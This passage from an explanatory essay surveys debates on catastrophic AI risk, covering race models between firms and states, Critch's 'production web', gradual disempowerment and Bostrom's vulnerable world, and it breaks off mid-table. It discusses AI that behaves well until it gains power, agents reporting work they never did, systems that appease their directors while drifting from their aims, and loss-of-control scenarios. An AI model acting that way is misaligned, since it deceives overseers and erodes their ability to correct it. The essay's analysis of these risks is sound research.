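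The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. It compares the problem to espionage. A good password stops an ordinary thief but not a foreign intelligence service, so the CIA also checks whether its employees are loyal. If the AI systems guarding a network are misaligned, adding more of them may not help.

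The comparison works only if AI becomes as formidable as an intelligence service. But the break-in at Hugging Face shows that the limits people set on a system can already fail. Least privilege depends on engineers finding every route a system might use, and a capable system is likely to be good at finding the ones they missed.

### What makes a risk "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, measurement can't settle the question in the same way,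 because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the assumptions behind the best-known story of misalignment, in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a system would have to work reliably on smaller jobs before anyone gave it that much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system might also behave well only until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals, and better AI will help them detect it.

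Trying AI on smaller jobs first works for systems that fail early. But the agent trained to collect a coin, which failed when the coin was moved, would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place, without deceiving anyone. A company can have years of good results and still know little about how a system will behave in a situation unlike any it tested.

The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction, arguing that forecasters can't calculate the risk of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry a good deal about AI eroding social trust, which nobody has modeled precisely. The AI Futures Project compares their attitude to that of people who, in early 2020, called a coronavirus pandemic too speculative to prepare for.

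The distinction is useful for deciding what to research, but calling a risk speculative doesn't show that it is small. Someone who picks up a revolver without knowing whether it is loaded faces a speculative risk in this sense, and the sensible response is to check the chambers. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it more carefully. If catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, a government has a strong reason to fund research on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks, though they would direct more of it to questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They oppose restricting people's freedom on the basis of probabilities they consider guesses.

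### Resilience or nonproliferation

Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but disagrees with them about the dangers. When he wrote in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in a second essay, published later that month by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, in hacking and biology for example. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling some products.

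They first clarify that slow diffusion explains why jobs are changing slowly but doesn't protect against criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or rebuild a factory before they attack. Whether misuse gets worse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. So normal job figures are not evidence that the dangers are normal, and Thompson and his critics agree on this.

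Kapoor and Narayanan then give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

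A measure can have these three features to different degrees, and the more it has of them, the stronger the case for it must be. Voluntary tests before release have little of any of them. A presidential decree banning the release of a model because someone might one day use it to attack a hospital would have all three. The same ban passed by the legislature after a debate would have only the first two.

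Proponents of this view doubt that governments could keep advanced AI in few hands, even with powers to restrict it. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspection, and it worked as well as it did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To stop them from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict publication and keep tightening its rules as training became cheaper. In the 1990s, the United States tried to limit the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

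Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. For years, free tools have found security flaws on a scale that no unaided human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the change was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They now want the same kind of help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

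Software is a favourable example for this view, because engineers can repair a flaw within days of finding it. Nobody can protect the human body against a new virus that quickly. For biological attacks, supporters of the view therefore rely on screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, as well as testing defences. Screening and tracking limit who can obtain a dangerous capability, so they are a form of nonproliferation, applied to pathogens instead of models. This makes the supporters' position more practical, but it means their disagreement with people who would restrict models is about where to put the restrictions.

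The two strategies also depend on each other. Suppose restrictions keep a powerful hacking model away from criminals for six months. The delay protects hospitals that can fix their systems in three months, but achieves much less for those that need two years. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

They acknowledge the weakest part of their case, which is that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local governments to act. They call the American government's record on this underwhelming. Even transparency rules and audits, which both camps support, had produced no concrete federal action when they wrote. Six months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called resilience the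 most neglected defence. The claim that ordinary policy can manage AI is therefore about what governments could do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that if governments go on neglecting resilience, the choice will be between poor preparation and the emergency measures they want to avoid.

Their advice on open models carries a different risk, because a government that later changes its policy can't recall models that people have already copied. In 2025 they recommended spreading access to AI, including through models that anyone can download, because competition and wide access strengthen defenders. They conceded this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advised governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

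The AI Futures Project asks whether a government could react quickly in such a world, and compares the task to enforcing sanctions on terrorists through thousands of cryptocurrencies instead of a few large banks. But the group expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and would concentrate on regulating them and on treaties between states, rather than banning open models and leaving companies alone.

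### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two sides set out eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The most important concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if it arrived within ten years, the world would not be normal at all.

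They therefore disagree largely about dates and what comes first. In the Asterisk article, the three *AI 2027* contributors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the world.

The two sides agree on more policy than their titles suggest. Both regard alignment as unsolved and want to fund research on it. Both think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current ones run critical systems on their own. They also want developers to submit to independent audits, governments to hire enough experts to follow the technology, and nobody to be able to automate AI research in secret. The grid company would have broken several of these rules. A government could adopt them without first deciding which side is right, and would need to decide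 that only for measures such as restricting open models.

### The predictions in late 2026

In the Asterisk article, both sides also thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests yet still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, and that it would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI.

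Progress on problems with checkable answers has been faster than that suggests. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof and a report on how much AI now speeds up AI research alarmed many people in the industry, and that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown. Recent evidence also weakens a narrower prediction from the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had already passed the median public forecaster, and projected from the recent trend that they would match "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records,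 by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute the prediction, but further improvement could.

The caution looks justified for everyday work. ShellBench, a test released in November 2026, gives agents 100 ordinary tasks with realistic clutter such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that agents running on the leading models failed four in ten of these tasks on average. Hale (2026) describes similar trouble on websites in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, so the flight to Paris is still a fair test. Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), on measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

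Agents do even worse at open-ended research. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked nine leading agents to write 15 follow-up papers each, on directions that scientists at American national laboratories had proposed. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that agents are far from replacing researchers. The results are less reassuring about control, because an operator who relies on an agent's own reports will often be misled.

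Narayanan said in July 2026 that his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates its own improvement. Udinmwen reports November figures from OpenAI that bear on that exception. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

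An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks is far from automating whole projects, but that figure is a poor guide to how long automation will take. Suppose a project consists of five tasks that must all succeed, and an agent's failures are independent. At a 46% success rate per task, the agent completes about 2% of projects without help. At 90% it completes 59%, and at 99% it completes 95%. Agents can therefore improve for years while people still have to check nearly everything, and then need far less checking after a fairly small further gain. A government that waits for agents to finish whole projects before it prepares may have little time left.

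## The view that competition between firms and states is the main danger

Narayanan and Kapoor trust regulators to stop companies from racing to cut corners on safety by penalizing careless firms. That requires someone with authority over all the competitors, and no one has authority over both the United States and China. Writers who see competition as the main danger think it could lead careful, well-meaning people into disaster, because each expects a rival to go ahead if they hold back.

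Some of these writers claim only that competition makes developers skimp on safety and release a dangerous machine they could have made safe. A good deal of mathematical work supports this claim. Others make the bolder claim that competition could ruin humanity even if no machine were badly misaligned, though the support for this is still mainly stories.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of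 causing a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the teams don't mind who wins, while at 1, each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. (Real AI researchers are in a similar position, since they know their resources but not how hard the problem is.) Both teams start with complete safety, so each wins half the time.

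If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.005 on average. The team therefore gains by cutting safety. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. At that level, a finished AI avoids disaster only half the time, so an extra percentage point of winning adds just 0.005, the same amount that the added risk subtracts. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

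With *n* teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is above 1. Having five teams instead of two would lower safety to 0.2 and raise the risk to 80%. Two teams would choose complete safety if either µ were 2, so that skill mattered more than cutting corners, or their enmity, *e*, were 0.5.

If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, a team's best choice at an enmity of 1 is a safety level of half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two thirds. Its safety therefore averages one third, and the risk rises to 67%.

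If the teams know both capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. The average lead is one third, so the risk is again 67%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could double its safety level to 0.6, because the other team would no longer take so large a risk to win.

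The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity means less risk in every row, and the teams are safest when they know nothing. But learning about a rival as well as oneself can lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, it falls from 56% to 42%. The paper's headline finding that danger grows with information is therefore a little too simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body.

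In the model, teams choose only once and can't react to each other, and nobody has time to learn how to make AI safer. Human extinction can't count as worse than victory for a hated rival. The model also assumes, without explaining why, that a careless team's AI may cause a disaster. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could accept all of the mathematics and still expect the race to do little harm.

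### Rivals who can react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Knowledge about safety advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can at full speed. There is no risk as long as the leading firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

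Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, its rival's progress at full speed reduces that by 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the rate of disaster is constant once the leader has gone too far. Each firm's profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety. Racing together is worth the extra 0.5 only if the rate of disaster is below 0.5.

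Above a rate of 0.5, both firms would be better off keeping pace. Between 0.5 and 1 they may still race, because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth of 1 (half of its own 2) while its rival races on. In this range the firms are in something like an assurance game, where either outcome can last. Above 1, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Both thresholds fall as safety research speeds up. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, they would be 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms would only have to slow down slightly to keep pace with it. Faster alignment research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, even if nobody's character or institutions improve. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms may still race within a range of risks.

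Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which looks like the opposite of the 2013 result. Their firms can hold back because each would respond if the other sped up. If new models stay hidden inside a company for some months, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams can't respond to each other, so a team that learns about its rivals learns only how much safety it must give up to compete. Information about a rival therefore helps when it lets the parties enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could help rivals notice sooner by letting outside evaluators watch their internal work.

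### Does fear of catastrophe restrain anyone?

Roussel and colleagues, whose two-state model was discussed earlier, think that a high enough cost of losing control would make both states want to pause. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy, because every player would suffer the same loss and it cancels out.

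The harm from a disaster can cancel out when a company decides whether to deploy before its rival. Suppose the first company to deploy gains 10, the second gains 2, and the first deployment has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, whichever company makes it. If each company would lose *D* in a disaster, deploying first is worth 10 − 0.2*D* and letting the rival go first is worth 2 − 0.2*D*. Going first is better by 8, however large *D* is.

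The risk cancels out only if it is the same whatever the company does. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses to make its systems safe runs none. The risk then no longer cancels out, and two frightened states can both prefer to pause. So fear restrains rivals only to the extent that one rival's restraint reduces the risk. If nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, or if the other side will rush ahead and win regardless, holding back achieves little. Whether restraint reduces the risk is partly a technical question about AI, which can't be answered with game theory.

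Roussel and colleagues argue that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause out of fear while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, so the leader's caution benefits the less careful state. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be sure that it would win by racing.

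Companies may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, even when they would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they would lose, on average, from achieving AGI. In the model, mergers and regulation of the industry's resources can help in some conditions, so the usual case for keeping markets competitive may not hold here.

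These models assume that players calculate the risks and payoffs of their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played such a race for money-like payoffs over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. The players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

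The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players and found that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more reckless, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The results fit the idea that rivalry itself makes people careless, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

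### How much the race might cost

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the harm from racing. The paper models three companies as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the result depends on those assumptions and is not a forecast.

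The companies go too fast because each wants the commercial prize for being first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When the risk at full speed is 75%, Gan attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the prize and the rest to the shared danger. When the risk at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for 44%. In the 75% case, making every company raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe. Limiting speed reduces the risk much more in this model, though one company slowing down alone achieves far less than a rule for all.

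The model also implies that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the safer pace. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish. Still, the result counts against the assumption that sharing research must speed up a race.

The benefit of going slowly comes from safety research. In Gan's model, a year of this research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If the researchers learned nothing in that year, slower development would only lengthen the period of danger. Gan also assumes that the catastrophe is a loss of control caused by misalignment. Like the 2013 model, this one is therefore compatible with the view that AI is a new kind of problem, because it assumes the machine is dangerous and calculates how much competition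 increases the danger.

### Disaster without a rogue machine

War is the simplest way a race could end badly without any machine escaping control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States that in a race with China it could lose, start a war, or lose control of the AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A government may also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines, and even if unfounded, this fear could make it quick to shoot in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the common view that this race is a prisoner's dilemma. They think governments overestimate the prize, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race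 too.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes the argument further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is to blame. In one story, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. The system retaliates automatically in one version, while in another human officers believe the report and retaliate. Everyone dies in both. A more reliable detector would help, and so would a relationship between the countries that didn't rest on threats of annihilation.

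His best-known story, the *production web*, concerns ordinary business:

1. Researchers publish a method that lets software plan and communicate well enough to manage a company, and competing firms sell "management assistants" based on it.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind. Managers in nearly every industry hand over their decisions, and some chief executives do too.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and power begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without any outside supplier.
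4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the human staff, who leave with generous payments.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily show in court that consumers have suffered.
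6. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them. When everyone finally realises that their aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then varies the story, but it ends the same way each time because companies still have to automate to keep up. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, some banks automate and stay in business, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind laxer ones. Citizens then ask their governments to shut the web down, and the governments find that they can't do so without a civil war.

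He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to continue whichever people or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from that restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group into going elsewhere.

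If a company slows down to let people check its decisions, faster competitors take its customers, and the industry as a whole goes on automating. Shutting down one company or repairing one AI system may therefore not change the outcome. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising humans. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

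Critch's story assumes that a large part of the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient. One reader who admires the post doubts this, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may revolt. The slow electrification of factories supports his doubt. For the story to work, only some companies need to automate fully and take business from the rest, but they would have to do so faster than legislators could respond.

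### Why would aligned firms ruin their owners?

The production web is also an odd example of disaster without misalignment, because Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from early training, when developers rewarded productive business practices. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the software was not aligned with its users. She accepted that well-aligned systems with different owners might still harm each other, as fishing fleets do when they overfish shared waters, but she didn't think the story showed this.

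Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the same point. He supposed that each company's AI really wanted to benefit the shareholders. Such a company would automate, trade and invest as hard as any other. But when people ran short of food or oxygen, it would work to secure supplies for its owners. If it saw the whole economy heading for ruin, it would explain the danger to its directors and ask for their help. Christiano asked which decision by an aligned chief executive would lead to its owners' deaths.

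Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition reduces it. At first the AI meets the directors regularly and takes their instructions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to go ahead without them. It may warn them that it will then serve them less well, but they accept this because their competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes that all the boards would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small imperfections also add up. A system that gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 has practically no chance of getting a million decisions in a row right.

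Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he considered a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting ever further from what they want a central example of what alignment research should prevent. In his view, owners wouldn't need constant meetings to stop a well-aligned system from taking their property. He soon published a similar story and blamed alignment in its title, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021).

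Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano thinks a rich automated economy would give up very little to preserve human values. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks companies that ignore those values could win early on. Suppose a ruthless company grows by 50% a year. A rival that spends a little on people and grows by 49% is only about 6% smaller after ten years. A rival that has to wait for human approval, and so grows by 25%, is less than a sixth of the size. Critch's story therefore depends mainly on how much waiting for approval slows a company, since providing for people may slow it very little. Better alignment would reduce the delay, because owners could safely let a trustworthy system act with fewer approvals.

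Carl Shulman, who helped develop the 2013 race model, thought that good alignment would largely prevent Critch's scenarios. He argued that an honest AI adviser would tell the leaders of the great powers that unregulated competition was about to kill them and their families. These leaders are few, control most of the relevant industry, and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought it unlikely.

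Another participant offered Shulman a harder case, in which loyal but incompetent military AI systems give their governments bad advice, and the resulting war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that governments would hand irreversible power to systems so poor at forecasting. This reply seems weak, because false confidence in military plans is common in history.

In the exchange, Critch guessed that the chance of extinction this century through a race in which two or more cultures gradually loosen their control was 10% or more, and that the chance of a takeover by a single AI power was about 3% at most. He didn't want alignment researchers to stop work, and he accepted that fixing either the alignment failure or the cooperation failure would prevent the catastrophe in his story. But he thought the next researcher to join the field would do more good by studying how companies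 and countries could bargain, because technology companies already have reasons to make their products obedient. Christiano replied that customers may be content with a system that only appears to obey, so commercial pressure may not produce enough alignment.

The production web only partly supports the argument that competition is a danger apart from misalignment. It shows how directors could knowingly choose worse-aligned systems, and why repairing one company's system might not help. But the companies in it end up pursuing aims that their owners never chose.

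### Losing influence bit by bit

Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in 2025 and introduced the term *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and the law, and partly because employers, governments and cultural industries need people. If AI does the work instead, people lose the bargaining power that came with being needed.

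Employers have to pay workers and listen to them because a strike would stop production. Once machines can do the same jobs, a strike no longer does the employer any harm. People also lose their part in economic decisions, as they do in the production web. Shareholders would still have an income, but they would depend on laws and software they no longer controlled.

People have so far produced the culture, such as songs, sermons and news reports, from which others form their opinions. An idea that harmed everyone who held it would eventually run short of people to pass it on. AI can produce and spread material without believing it or being harmed by it, and whoever deploys the AI can tune that material to exploit human weaknesses. Human tastes would then have less influence on which ideas survive, and people might come to want things that are bad for them.

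Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey. A state that taxed automated companies and used AI for its administration and police would depend much less on its citizens' consent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the result as an effective bureaucracy without working means of democratic participation. Such a state could keep order and deliver services for years while ordinary people lost any way to change its course.

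The losses can reinforce one another. Citizens who no longer earn wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes. AI-generated news may persuade citizens that nothing is wrong. Nobody has to plan this, and it can happen even if each AI system does just what its owner asked, because such a system still removes the owner's need for other people. This argument therefore supports the bolder claim about competition better than the production web does.

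Christiano's question still applies in part, since an AI that served each citizen's interests could warn them and help them to organise. But most people might not own a powerful AI, and one that serves a company or a dictator need not help anyone else. Aligning each system with its owner doesn't settle how much power each owner should have.

Kasirzadeh, also in 2025, distinguished *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. An accumulative one builds up as many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from the next. In her scenario the harms are manipulation, insecurity from cyberattacks and new diseases, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. A society may be able to survive any one of these alone, and criminals or careless companies could cause most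 of them with AI systems that work as intended.

Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles Sornette's endogenous instability, in which a small shock can bring down a weakened system. It ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, may leave a society that runs smoothly but no longer for the benefit of people. A government could prepare for collapse by investing in resilience, such as backup systems and stockpiles. These measures would not restore citizens' influence, and might even help a state that ignores its citizens last longer.

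### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks neither gradual scenario is likely to unfold as described, because the people in them move towards disaster without resisting. The scenarios include only *positive feedback*, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and no *negative feedback*, such as protests, strikes or new laws, that would slow the process. Jedlička argues that technology is the main actor in both scenarios, and that they leave out several well-known social processes, including organised opposition, conflict and the way people interpret events.

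Interpretation matters because beliefs can have effects whether or not they are true. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People may likewise react to advanced AI before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden disruption caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, and such a disruption may happen even if the breakthrough never does. Countries could also adopt AI at very different speeds, so some would turn back after seeing what happened to others.

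This is a good reason to doubt any single path, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. A violent conflict over AI could be a global catastrophe, and a frightened government might race harder instead of slowing down. Opposition also has to come early. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose their usual means of resistance. A general strike, for example, is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers.

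People also have to notice that something is wrong. In the fastest version of Critch's story, self-running businesses build huge numbers of free houses and fill the news with favourable reports about themselves. Some officials worry, but most people think humanity has been extremely lucky.

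## The view that AI belongs with other man-made catastrophic risks

Some researchers group AI with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change because rivalry between great powers produced catastrophic risks long before anyone was racing to build AI. Cold War nuclear arsenals, for example, peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. People create all four dangers, and they continue to do so partly because no authority can restrain everyone involved. A war, or a collapse of trust between governments, would make each danger harder to manage. On this view, a government that wants to prevent catastrophe should direct much of its effort at what the risks have in common.

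People can hold this view without thinking AI is ordinary. Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, the philosophers who developed some of the view's main tools, are also well known for warning about machines with goals of their own. These tools are meant to reveal causes and remedies that a specialist in one danger might miss.

### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes existential risks from *risk factors*, which raise the total risk whether or not they could end humanity by themselves. In medicine, smoking is a risk factor because it makes several diseases more likely. Ord's leading example is a war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that it would fall by a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points, if people could be sure that no such war would happen. He puts the direct risk of existential catastrophe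 from nuclear war and from climate change at only about 0.1 percentage points each.

A war could make AI more dangerous. A government that was losing might use an AI weapon before its engineers had finished testing it. Scientists in hostile countries would stop sharing what they knew about safety, and neither side would let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

By Ord's own estimates, however, peace would leave most of the risk from AI in place. He puts the risk from misaligned AI at about 10 percent, so even if peace took the whole 1.7 percentage points off that figure, more than eight would remain. These are one philosopher's guesses, but the case for reducing AI risk mainly by preventing war requires either a much lower estimate of AI risk or a much larger effect from peace.

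Smaller disasters can also be risk factors. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the crowding kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, an AI-run cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week might do limited harm in a normal year but far more during a pandemic.

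### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easier to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long, and somebody would have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks luck, more than careful policy, has protected humanity from black balls so far.

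His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security is at stake.
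- People and governments have many different motives. Many are largely selfish, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

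Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable. Each has a possible counterpart in AI:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
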